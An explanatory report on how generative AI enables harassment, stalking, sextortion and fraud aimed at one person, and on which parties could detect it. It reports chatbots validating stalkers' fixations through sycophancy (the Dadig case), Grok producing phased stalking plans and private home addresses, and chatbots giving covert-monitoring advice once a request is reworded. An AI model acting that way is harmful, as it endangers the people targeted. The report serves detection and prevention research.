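# AI-enabled harm to one person at a time, and how providers could detect it

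## What one-to-one harm is and who can see it happening

One-to-one harm is aimed at a particular person and needs no public audience to succeed. Generative AI systems can help someone inflict it in private by producing text, images, audio or video on request. Much of the public worry about misuse of these systems concerns content that many people see, such as election disinformation, or attacks that hurt many people at once.

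One-to-one harm takes three main forms. Harassment is repeated abuse or unwanted contact directed at one person, and it becomes stalking when the offender also follows or monitors that person. Sextortion is threatening to release sexual images, real or generated, unless the victim provides money, more images or sexual acts. Tailored fraud is deception for money that uses what the offender knows about the victim, for instance a phone call in the cloned voice of the victim's daughter.

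In sextortion, the offender may not need an image. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images, defines image-based sexual abuse to include merely threatening to create or share such an image. In other cases, fabricated material only has to convince an official. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, a Florida nurse reportedly spent two days in jail for allegedly breaking a no-contact order. The evidence was text messages that her former boyfriend had allegedly generated and attributed to her.

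### Reach and offender volume

Reach, the number of people who see a piece of content, is easy to confuse with offender volume, the number of targets or messages that one offender or group handles. A lone stalker who writes to a former partner is low on both. A scam compound, a site where an organised group runs fraud as a business, has equally low reach because each message has one reader, but it may target hundreds of victims at a time. A teenager who posts a fake nude of a classmate to a school group chat has one target but perhaps a few hundred viewers.

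This difference determines which detection methods can work, because the common ones need the same content to be seen or uploaded more than once. When many people see a post, some of them report it and a moderator reviews it. Platforms, meaning services that carry content between people, also compare uploads with hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images already identified as abusive. Hashes work well for pictures that circulate for years but fail on a picture that an offender has just generated. This weakness worried the child-safety specialists brought together for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026).

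When an offender targets many people, the repetition stands out even though each message looks unremarkable and has a single reader. For example, one account may carry on two hundred near-identical courtships, or twenty accounts may ask for payment to the same bank account. A stalker with one target leaves no such pattern, so a detector has only the content of his conversations and whatever his target chooses to report.

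Scam specialists told Kelley and colleagues that a person who once had time to message a few people can now oversee dashboards of chatbots writing to many more. An offender with only one target can use the same tools. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) discusses how to trace AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, back to the people who run them. One of its examples is a romance-scam agent that holds hundreds of conversations at once, and it notes that the same set-up could harass one former partner or blackmail one former employer. A detector that counts conversations would catch the romance scam but miss the harassment and the blackmail. Some laws and platform rules can miss such cases for a similar reason, because they depend on the size of the audience.

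### One case, seen from four places

In an invented case, Daniel used to work with Maria and knows from her public posts that her son Luca is studying abroad. He asks a chatbot for a short message from a student whose phone has broken and who needs rent money tonight, and he pastes in some of Luca's own posts so that the style matches. He copies the result to his phone, opens a messaging app account under a new number, and sends the text to Maria, who transfers the money to the bank account he names.

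Four parties might have noticed something: the AI provider (the company that runs the chatbot), the messaging platform, the bank or police, and Maria herself.

| Stage | AI provider | Messaging platform | Bank or police | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel prompts the chatbot | The whole conversation and Daniel's account details | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| He copies the text to his phone | At most, that the conversation stopped | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
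| He sends it from a new number | Nothing | A new account contacting one person; the words too, unless the app encrypts them end to end | Nothing | A message that seems to come from Luca |
| Maria reads it and pays | Nothing | A reply, and perhaps a block or a report | The bank sees a customer approve a payment to a new recipient; the police see nothing until she reports it | The request, the number and the payment details, but neither Daniel nor the chatbot |

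The AI provider is the only party with a record of the planning, and that record is ambiguous because Luca, with a broken phone and rent due, could type nearly the same request. The provider never learns whether Daniel sent the message or whether Maria paid. The bank sees the money move but doesn't know what Maria read beforehand. Maria has the message, but she may not realise anything is wrong until she speaks to her son.

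Who can see what depends on the tools Daniel uses. If he also clones Luca's voice with another company's product, two AI providers each see half of the preparation. If he runs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and use without the developer seeing it, the provider column is empty. A provider can see more if Daniel has an agent write the message, send it and answer Maria's replies. If the agent runs on the provider's model, her replies pass through the provider's systems too. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a method in which an authority plants a marker, which the paper calls a canary, in text that the agent will read. In a romance scam, that text can be the victim's reply.

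Combining the evidence that different organisations hold takes cooperation, and people who do this work say there is too little of it. Between March 2024 and January 2025, Kelley and colleagues held five workshops with 43 experts in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online services. The scam specialists wanted law enforcement, governments, banks, telephone companies, technology platforms and charities to share more data and tools. These are expert opinions, gathered at Google offices by a team made up mostly of Google staff, and the study did not measure how much any party can see. One expert described a man who reported that someone was using an AI-generated image of him for sextortion. The image was legal in the country that hosted it, but it broke the platform's own rules, so the expert's organisation could get it removed. Without the man's report, the case might never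 have reached anyone able to act.

### Classifiers and their mistakes

A large AI provider handles far more conversations than its staff could read, so it relies on classifiers, programs that assign content to a category such as "harassment" or "not harassment". When a classifier puts a conversation in a forbidden category, the system raises a flag, an automated signal that the conversation or account may break the rules. A flag is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove a violation.

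A classifier can make a mistake by letting Daniel's request through or by flagging Luca's. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, so it measures how well the classifier avoids the first mistake. The false-positive rate measures the second mistake, as the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is an honest user's chance of being flagged, which matters to a student who wants help with a message to his mother. An employee who reviews flagged conversations also needs to know the precision, the share of those conversations that come from offenders, because it determines how much of the day will be spent on innocent people. When offenders are rare, most flagged conversations can come from honest users even if the classifier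 seldom flags them.

If a provider adjusts a classifier to react to weaker signs, recall rises, but the classifier also flags more honest users. Recall is also the hardest of the three to measure, because the provider would have to know about the harmful conversations its system missed. In Maria's case, nobody would tell the provider. She does not know that a chatbot wrote the message, let alone which one, so she complains to the bank or the police.

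### What incident counts miss

Outside researchers have even less to work with, and most of them start from press reports. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), by a team at Google DeepMind and two other Google organisations, presents a taxonomy of misuse based on 191 cases from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024. The team found these cases with a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and with its own keyword search. It sorted the tactics into those that exploit AI systems' capabilities, such as impersonating a real person, and those that attack the systems themselves.

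Nearly nine in ten cases involved exploiting ordinary AI capabilities, and most required little technical skill, so a stalker or blackmailer needs no special expertise. The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27% of cases), followed by scams and fraud at 18%, while harassment made up about 6%. The team tagged the tactic "scaling and amplification" 44 times and "targeting and personalisation" 7 times.

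Media reports don't establish that misuse for large audiences is several times more common than misuse against one person. Marchal and colleagues warn that the media favour sensational incidents and that covert misuse may go unreported. A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, one of their examples, is public from the moment someone posts it. A blackmail message to a teenager becomes a media report only if somebody tells a journalist or the case reaches a court, and a victim who pays to keep an image secret has strong reasons to avoid both.

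Later classifications have not solved this problem. A widely used scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has separate categories for "influence at scale" and "mass harm". A third category, as worded in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), includes fraud, blackmail, humiliating sexual imagery and plagiarism. An investment advert with a fake celebrity, which thousands of people may see, therefore falls into the same category as a threat to one person. An older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports, put 329 of 426 malicious-actor incidents in this third category. The database's own tally under the same heading is 193.

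Severity is even harder to determine. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any chart of "severe" cases.

The raw number of recorded incidents is rising. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 new incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and notes that the database leans towards English-language media and highly visible events. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) covers the newest batch, from May to July 2026. It lists 148 new entries, of which 27 concern scams and impersonation and 12 concern synthetic sexual imagery, a category that includes blackmail and extortion.

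Atherton cautions against treating these groups as measures of how often each harm occurs. One entry covers an investment-scam network that used 15,500 web domains, while another covers a resident of Indore, in India, who reportedly lost about $2,000 to a caller with an AI-generated version of a relative's voice, yet each counts as one incident. The totals also depend on where the editors look. When Atherton searched the local press in Kosovo, he found a cluster of cases that had received little or no attention abroad. Collecting more incidents does not help much with private harm if they come from the same kind of source. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an automated monitor that had collected about 17,600 incidents and hazards by September 2026, all from news articles.

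Victims' own reports give much larger numbers. The AI Incident Database's numbering, which covers every kind of AI incident since the project began, had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The FBI's internet crime centre received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025 alone, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). A complaint is weaker evidence than a documented incident, since a victim may blame AI wrongly. But many victims will also fail to recognise that AI was used, and the FBI thinks its figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

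The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. That is roughly 350 people, about the same as the number of incidents of all kinds that the database recorded for 2025. The figure leaves out people who don't know that such images of them exist.

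## Harassment and stalking of one person

Harassment and stalking do not require AI. After his marriage ended, Jason Leidel, a US Navy officer, spent several years emailing false allegations about his ex-wife to get her fired from her teaching job and evicted, according to The Washington Times (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Dover Man Sentenced to 41 Months in Federal Prison* (2025) describes how, over five years, Jason Subirana of New Hampshire used anonymous phone numbers and email accounts to invent a stalker and frighten three women he was in relationships with. Neither source mentions AI.

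Generative AI can speed up this kind of abuse and supply skills the offender lacks. It can fabricate documents about the target, impersonate her, alter images of her and gather information about her. A chatbot can also validate the offender's fixation, which may affect whether he wants to continue.

### Fabricated documents and information gathering

An offender usually sends a fabricated document to someone with power over the target, such as an employer, a landlord or a court. Leidel had to write his own accusations, but a language model can make the same accusations look like a formal complaint, a professional assessment or a record of messages that nobody sent. It also removes the clumsy writing that used to be one clue that a complaint came from an angry former partner. The document can do harm even if only one reader believes it, as with the Florida nurse who reportedly went to jail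 over invented text messages. The target may not learn that the document exists until she loses her job or the police arrive.

To gather information about someone, an offender used to have to search social media, public records and data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal details), then work out which results referred to the right person. A chatbot with web access can do this in one answer. Each fact may already be public, but a home address and a daily routine are more dangerous together than separately.

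### Impersonation and altered images: the Florence case

James Florence, an IT professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, used AI to impersonate a woman and to make sexual images. Prosecutors first charged him in September 2024 with cyberstalking a university professor. According to the Plymouth Independent, he had met her through a mutual friend and attended parties at her house, and he began stalking her in late 2017. Her name, picture and personal details appeared on at least 13 websites, and the harassment involved 27 accounts, according to The Star's *US man used AI chatbots to cyberstalk women for 7 years* (2024).

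Florence programmed at least three chatbots with the professor's identity. The chatbots held sexually explicit conversations with strangers and told them how to contact or find her, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a Swansea University study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, adds that he gave the chatbots details such as her husband's workplace and the date of her mother's death. One chatbot invited users to come over, and strangers parked outside her house. The professor was not part of these conversations, so she could not have blocked or reported them as she might a threatening message.

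Florence also took photographs from women's online accounts and altered them so that the women appeared nude or engaged in sexual acts. He posted the results with names and home addresses. Prosecutors describe thousands of images as "fake, AI-generated, or photoshopped" without saying how many fall into each group. Nudify tools, covered in the next section, have since made such images much easier to produce. Some strangers who saw the pictures then committed sextortion, demanding real ones from the women and threatening to send the fakes to their families, friends and colleagues.

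Investigators identified more than a dozen victims between 2008 and 2024, two of whom were minors when he began. Florence pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography. On July 23, 2025, a federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release. He had used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, or about two per platform, so most of those companies probably saw only a small part of what he was doing.

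AI-generated sexual images have been part of other stalking prosecutions. James Strahler, accused of cyberstalking former partners, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries, according to WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026).

### Validation: the Dadig case

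A chatbot may have encouraged Brett Dadig, an aspiring influencer from Whitehall, near Pittsburgh, who harassed 11 women between May and November 2025. Several of the women worked at gyms. Dadig turned up at their homes and workplaces, followed them, posted their pictures and locations, and talked about them on his podcast. He referred to breaking their jaws and fingers, and he violated protection orders that two of them had obtained. When gyms in one city banned him, he moved on to another city, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026).

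Prosecutors alleged that Dadig treated ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend". Court Watch reported their allegation that it encouraged him to keep making the podcast despite his "haters" and to visit more gyms to find women. Ward, in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*, says Dadig himself claimed that ChatGPT encouraged him to continue.

A grand jury indicted Dadig on 14 counts in December 2025, and he pleaded guilty to 11 of them on March 19, 2026. In October 2026 a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026). The conviction establishes that he stalked and threatened the women, but not how much ChatGPT contributed. After the indictment, FindLaw noted that prosecutors had not charged OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, or accused it of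 wrongdoing. Dadig's lawyer told the court that his client had been severely mentally ill at the time. TribLive reported that Dadig has a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and was hospitalized three times that autumn.

Still, the encouragement has a plausible mechanism. Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, which favours replies that please the user and can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user's beliefs. A friend who hears about a woman who has stopped answering might ask what she said or get tired of the subject, whereas a chatbot usually has only the user's version and can keep discussing it all night.

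Journalists at Futurism found at least ten cases in which chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, fed a user's fixation on another real person, according to McGlynn and colleagues. Some replies supported a false belief that the two shared a special bond, while others insisted that the target had wronged the user. McGlynn and colleagues also cite a Rolling Stone report on a man who stalked many women, which included screenshots of ChatGPT affirming his delusions about them.

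A chatbot's validation can go beyond agreeing with a user to reinforcing a belief the user has questioned. A writer named Small told CBS News that ChatGPT's replies had included a promise that she would meet her soulmate. When she asked whether this person was real, the assurances became stronger. Small did not harass anyone, and the soulmate was not someone she knew. But similar assurances about an identifiable person could give a user a reason to ignore that person's refusals.

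Some chatbots validate such beliefs more than others. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes an experiment in which researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis. xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini encouraged the delusions. IBTimes UK reported that only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant rated as low-risk and high-safety, a reversal for OpenAI, whose older GPT-4o had a poor safety profile. Because the user was invented, the experiment can't show what a real person would have done next.

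### Whether chatbots help when asked

Journalists and campaigners have also tested whether chatbots give practical help with stalking. When Futurism asked how a stalker would pursue a former partner, Grok produced detailed instructions divided into escalating phases. It also suggested places to wait for celebrities and drew up a plan for following an invented classmate. The plan became more specific as the journalists added details, because Grok could search for sports schedules and social media profiles.

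In another test, Futurism's journalists gave Grok the names of people who were not public figures. Grok returned ten correct current home addresses, seven outdated ones and four correct workplace addresses, according to a summary, *Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Ordinary People, Investigation Finds* (2025). Futurism reported that Grok declined outright only once, whereas ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined to provide addresses. An outdated address can also cause harm by sending an offender to the home of a stranger or a relative.

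A smaller test by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had a similar result. Its author asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four refused, at least at first. But the question didn't name anyone or give a reason for wanting the address. A real offender might give a believable reason and keep trying after the first refusal.

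Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, told McGlynn and colleagues that in the charity's own tests, chatbots had given advice on monitoring someone covertly and avoiding identification. Some chatbots refused a direct request but gave similar information when the testers approached the subject differently. This is hard to fix by refusing more often, because a woman who fears her former partner needs to know how he might track her, and much of that information would also be useful to him.

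These tests show that some chatbots have helped with stalking requests, but not how often chatbots refuse them. To measure that, researchers would have to give each model the same large set of requests, including harmless ones that look suspicious, and repeat the test whenever a model changes. The models EPIC tested are already about a year old.

xAI's own instructions may explain part of Grok's behaviour. McGlynn and colleagues found that they direct Grok to assume good intent and to refuse only when a user clearly intends a prohibited activity. A stalker who asks about somebody's workplace has no reason to make his intention clear. The team also found no sign in xAI's published safety evaluations that the company had tested for help with stalking.

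The Swansea team searched seven academic databases and the wider web to find out how much research existed on such harms. The search, which finished at the end of January 2026, found 2,345 records. After excluding irrelevant ones, the team had 16 studies: 12 academic papers and four policy reports. Of the 12 papers, six concerned the companion chatbot Replika, nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier, and only five were peer reviewed.

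Only one paper explicitly treated its subject as violence against women. In another, Matteo Collu and colleagues asked language models how to harass specific people online and received guidance that included surveillance techniques, but they did not discuss stalking of women. McGlynn and colleagues call this "epistemic invisibility", meaning that researchers record a behaviour without recognising the kind of harm it represents.

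The team also interviewed 15 experts from support services, technology and law. One, from the technology sector, said his company treated what users typed into its chatbot as private and scanned it only for child sexual abuse material, so automated scanning would not alert his team to stalking requests. The researchers could not interview victims safely within a five-month project, so they relied on organisations that support victims.

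The Swansea team used this material to build a typology of four roles. A chatbot can initiate abuse, enable a user to commit it, take part in abusive role-play, or normalise abuse by excusing it. The team places stalking mainly under enabling and argues that such help is "markedly more dangerous" than earlier technology-facilitated abuse because the advice is personal and comes with encouragement. The argument is reasonable, but the study did not compare offenders who used chatbots with offenders who did not. The team acknowledges that search engines offer similar information on grooming, though more slowly and with less tailoring.

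### What the offenders could have done without AI

Florence could have done most of this without a chatbot. He began in 2008, long before today's chatbots, and his technical knowledge helped him hide his identity. Fake accounts, edited photographs and published addresses predate generative AI. As a rough comparison, he wrote a false sexual persona for another victim and posted her home address with an invitation to strangers. The Justice Department mentions no chatbot in describing this.

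So Florence did not need a chatbot to invite strangers to a woman's home, but a chatbot, unlike a posted profile, can answer each stranger's questions at any hour without the offender being there. Measuring the effect of this would require knowing how many strangers contacted or visited each woman, and for how long. The Justice Department's account does not include those figures.

Dadig did not need AI to follow women or record a podcast, and stalkers persisted for long periods before chatbots were common. Byron Cardozo, arrested in 2018, had pursued a former schoolmate for 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced for Extensive Cyberstalking and Threats Campaign*. If ChatGPT had an effect in Dadig's case, it probably strengthened his wish to continue or suggested where to go next.

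The chatbot may also have made no difference. McGlynn and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT has close to a billion weekly users, so some stalkers will use it just as other people do. Finding it on an offender's phone is therefore weak evidence that it contributed to the stalking. The content and timing of the conversations would be more informative.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
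|---|---|---|
| Assistance | The chatbot supplied something that the offender then used and could not easily have obtained elsewhere | He already had the information or skill, or had done the same to earlier targets |
| Encouragement | He expressed doubt or described a setback, the replies favoured continuing, and his behaviour then escalated | The escalation came first, or he ignored replies that urged him to stop |
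| Coincidence | The conversations concerned unrelated matters, or the harassment followed the same course without them | Particular replies repeatedly preceded matching acts |

The evidence for assistance is strong in Florence's case, because the chatbots gave strangers the professor's details. For Dadig, the public evidence fits encouragement but can't rule out other explanations. Mental illness could have increased both his chatbot use and his harassment of women. It could also have made him more susceptible to encouragement, so both explanations could be partly right. Comparing complete, dated conversations with the timing of his hospital stays and his contacts with each woman would help distinguish these explanations. A few quotations would not help, because a prosecutor or a defendant may choose the most striking ones.

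An AI provider may hold those records. OpenAI reported the ChatGPT conversations of Darren Zhou, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, to the FBI over threats against his former girlfriend (IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans*, 2026). Providers could also use their records to study whether validation drives harassment across many users. If it does, users fixated on a real person should escalate less often after a company replaces a sycophantic model with a more cautious one. The provider would see only what users chose to tell the chatbot.

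McGlynn and colleagues explain that in England and Wales, someone who intentionally assists or encourages a crime can be criminally liable even if the offender would have committed it anyway. It is hard to prove that the provider of a general-purpose chatbot intended to help. They suggest this might be possible if the provider knew that people were widely using its service for personalised stalking advice, but one stalker's conversations would not show wide use. Doe v. OpenAI, a civil suit covered later with reports from victims, concerns what a company should do about a single user.

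## Sextortion with generated images

Some of the strangers who saw James Florence's fake pictures used them to blackmail the women depicted. Generated images have changed sextortion mainly in that offenders no longer need a real sexual image to make a threat. An ordinary photograph can be enough, even if the victim has never sent anyone a nude.

Most of the research is about teenagers, and much of it comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit. NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from technology companies and the public.

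### From contact to threat

*Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender* (Coffren, 2025), NCMEC's testimony to the US Senate, describes how financial sextortion usually works. The offender opens a fake account with someone else's pictures and contacts a teenager, typically a boy of 14 to 17, posing as a friend of a friend or a possible girlfriend. Once the boy trusts the account, the offender persuades him to send a nude image, then threatens to release it unless he pays.

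Thorn, a non-profit that develops technology against child sexual exploitation, studied NCMEC's reports in 2024. It found that the offender typically sends a supposed nude first, so that the teenager feels he is returning a favour.

With a generated image, an offender can skip grooming and blackmail a child in the first message. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) describes offenders who take a child's face from public social media, or from a school or community post, and use it to make an explicit image. According to Axios' *AI's darkest turn*, Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said that some children who had never spoken to the offender received fakes made from a profile picture.

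Some cases combine the two sequences. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes children who refused to send a nude, so the offender made a fake one and used it to demand real ones. If the child gives in, the offender has a genuine image and a stronger threat. The standard advice to children, never to send a nude, therefore no longer protects them completely, as Melissa Stroebel of Thorn says in an interview with Gioino (2026), in *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM*.

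Many offenders make such fakes with nudify tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) explains that people could already do this with photo-editing software, but convincing results took time and expertise. Nudify tools require almost no skill, and they have become a business. The publication Indicator estimated that 85 websites selling the service might together be worth up to $36 million a year, according to RTÉ's *Sextortion scams increase with rise of AI 'nudify' apps*.

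McNulty told Axios that in late 2023 NCMEC noticed the blackmail of children getting much faster, taking hours instead of days or even years. But speed alone is weak evidence that an offender used AI, because blackmail with real images can also be very quick. In a report from Iowa that Coffren cites, it started five minutes after the child sent a real image.

### Why the threat works in private

An offender can make the threat frightening without showing the image to anyone else. Coffren describes offenders who send dozens of messages in under an hour, start a countdown, or show the victim a list of friends who would receive the picture. In a Louisiana case, the offender threatened to send the image to 50 of the victim's female friends.

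Knowing that the image is fake may not reassure the victim, because other people might still believe it. According to McNulty, offenders tell children, "No one is going to believe this isn't you." A 15-year-old girl in Thorn's research on deepfake nudes said that victims cannot prove an image is fake and that their face is probably in it. A frightened teenager also cannot easily find out whether the fake is convincing, since that would mean showing it to someone.

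An offender who wants money also has a reason not to publish the image, because releasing it removes the victim's main reason to pay and may prompt the victim to tell an adult or the police. Keeping it private lets the offender ask again, as in the Louisiana case, where a demand for $200 was followed by another for $100. NCMEC (2026) warns that paying or cooperating rarely stops the blackmail. Some offenders do carry out the threat, but NCMEC's totals do not show how many.

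Victims can suffer serious harm even if nobody else sees the picture. For *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (2025), Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues surveyed 1,953 people aged 16 to 18, 220 of whom had experienced sextortion. One in five victims had complied with a demand. Offenders asked for money about as often as for intimate material, but victims were more likely to send intimate material (15.5%) than money, a gift card or anything else of financial value (9.1%). Removal rules come too late for this kind of harm. The US Take It Down Act, for instance, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a victim's request, but that does not affect a picture that is still on the offender's phone.

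### Elijah Heacock

In early 2025, Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old from Glasgow, Kentucky, received an AI-generated nude image of himself. The sender demanded $3,000 to keep it from his friends and family. Elijah died by suicide soon afterwards. His parents learned of the blackmail only when they found the messages on his phone, according to CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes*. They had never heard the word "sextortion" before the investigation into his death.

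RTÉ is slightly more cautious and calls the image "apparently" AI-generated. Neither outlet names a suspect or the tool that produced the image, so it is unclear from the public accounts whether the sender was working alone or targeting many teenagers at once. The demand was in a private message, and the people best placed to help Elijah did not know about it.

WKYU (2025) reported that Kentucky made sextortion a felony that March and required schools and law enforcement agencies to teach people about it. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have died by suicide after financial sextortion, a count that includes cases with real images.

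NCMEC advises children to get help before deciding whether to pay, and tells them that the blackmailer is to blame even if they made a choice they regret. Its free Take It Down service, which is separate from the Act, covers real and generated images of people under 18. A young person can use it anonymously to create a hash of an image without the image leaving their device, and participating platforms use the hash to find and remove copies.

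### What NCMEC's figures count

NCMEC received more than 36,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025, or about 137 a day. Coffren's December 2025 testimony gives a lower figure for 2024, more than 33,000. WKYU reported just over 10,000 for 2022 and more than 26,000 for 2023.

These totals do not show how many offenders used AI. They also do not measure how quickly the crime is growing, because the reporting rules changed. Since May 2024, US law has required platforms to report online enticement, NCMEC's category for cases in which someone approaches a child online for sexual purposes. That category includes financial sextortion, so some of the increase may come from platforms reporting cases they would not have reported before.

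News coverage sometimes confuses financial sextortion with the broader category of online enticement. CBS News said that NCMEC had received more than 500,000 reports of sextortion scams in a year. That figure is close to the 546,000 reports of all online enticement in 2024, and more than ten times the number for financial sextortion.

Coffren's one figure for financial sextortion with AI is the 75 reports that members of the public sent NCMEC in the first half of 2025. NCMEC received 23,593 reports of financial sextortion in the same period, but dividing one number by the other would be misleading, because most reports of sextortion come from companies and the 75 came only from the public. The 75 also leave out victims who told nobody and those who did not realise that the offender had used AI.

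Articles about sextortion often cite a 1,325% rise in reports involving generative AI between 2023 and 2024. The figure covers all reports with any connection to both generative AI and child sexual exploitation, which rose from 4,700 to 67,000. These include reports of blackmail with fake nudes, but also of offenders asking a chatbot for advice on grooming, altering existing abuse images, and making new ones for their own use.

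The total rose sharply again in 2025, to 1.5 million, but about 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon AI Services. Amazon had scanned the data it uses to train AI models and reported files that seemed to match known child sexual abuse material. McNulty called the volume "really an outlier" in a Bloomberg interview, also published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). NCMEC says Amazon's reports contained nothing investigators could act on.

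In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains how the confusion arose. The CyberTipline form has a single checkbox for "Generative AI", and companies tick it for different reasons. One may have found a generated image, and another a real photograph in its training data. Amazon said that none of the material it reported was AI-generated, and that it had deliberately set its scanner to catch too much, which produced a high percentage of false positives. For months, journalists and politicians had treated the reports as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images.

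Training data may also account for part of the earlier 1,325% rise. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports of all kinds in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn. If it ticked the box on most of them, those reports would make up nearly half of that year's 67,000. NCMEC's page breaks down the 2025 total by type but not the 2024 total, so this is a guess.

Even without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is several times the 2024 total. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse material. About 133,000 others did not explain how the offender had used AI. Misuse has probably grown, but so has detection, and Coffren attributes part of the increase to a few AI companies that began screening for known abuse material. The published categories do not count blackmail separately.

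### What young people report

Surveys come closer to measuring how often offenders use fakes, because researchers can ask victims directly. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 across the United States online in September and October 2024. Thorn asked respondents whether anyone had ever threatened to share a sexual image of them, "real or fake", to make them do something. Respondents aged 18 to 20 answered about their experiences before they turned 18.

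Twenty-four percent said yes, including 20% of those aged 13 to 17. Thorn asked these 285 victims how the offender had obtained the image and let them choose more than one answer. Thirteen percent, or roughly 37 people, chose "They used AI technology to create a deepfake nude of you". Twenty-three percent said the offender had used a picture of somebody else and claimed it showed the victim. Blackmail with a false image therefore does not require AI, but a generated image with the victim's own face is harder to deny.

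Other studies give different figures, largely because the researchers asked about different things.

| Source | Group | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, study of NCMEC reports | Children in financial sextortion cases | They had shared no images, and the offender used one that was in some way fake | 11% |
| Thorn, sextortion survey | 285 US victims | The offender used AI to make a deepfake nude of them | 13% |
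| Wolbers and colleagues | 220 Australian victims | Someone had digitally manipulated the material | 41% |
| Thorn, deepfake survey | All 1,200 US respondents | Someone had made deepfake nudes of them, with or without blackmail | 6% |

The Australian figure is much higher than the others, but "digitally manipulated" could also describe a real nude edited without AI. The 6% figure comes from the same group of young Americans as the 13% figure, but it includes fakes made by classmates as a joke or to bully someone.

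The surveys rely on what victims report, but a victim may not be able to tell how an offender made an image, and some victims will not want to discuss it, even anonymously. The surveys are also more than two years old, and image generators have improved since then. Fakes probably already played a part in a noticeable minority of sextortion cases in 2024, and the current share could be considerably higher.

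Organised groups abroad use fakes, but so do people who have met the victim in person. In the Australian survey, 32% of victims who had met the offender in person said the material was manipulated, compared with 47% of those who had met the offender only online. Thorn found that 36% of victims knew the offender offline, most often as a current or former partner or someone from school. A system that looks for repetition would probably miss a former boyfriend with one fake picture, just as it would miss a lone stalker.

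Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline for reporting child sexual abuse imagery, found a guide that encouraged offenders to use nudify tools to blackmail children, RTÉ reported. The guide's author claimed to have successfully blackmailed some 13-year-old girls. The IWF also said that reports of fakes "seem to be closely linked" with reports of financial sextortion.

This shows that some offenders planned to use fakes for blackmail, but not how many, and the author may have been boasting. Gioino reports the IWF's best-known figure, that its analysts found 3,443 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. That count does not show whether anyone used the videos to threaten a child.

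### Who could notice what

An image provider has the earliest opportunity to intervene. It can see when a user uploads a photograph of a clothed person and asks for a nude version. It cannot see whether the user plans to blackmail that person, but it can refuse without knowing. If the person looks like a child, the request is unacceptable whatever the motive. For adults, the provider can refuse to undress any real person, since it cannot reliably check consent. This safeguard works even when there is only one request and one victim. It fails when the offender uses a nudify tool, because the company that runs the tool sells these images.

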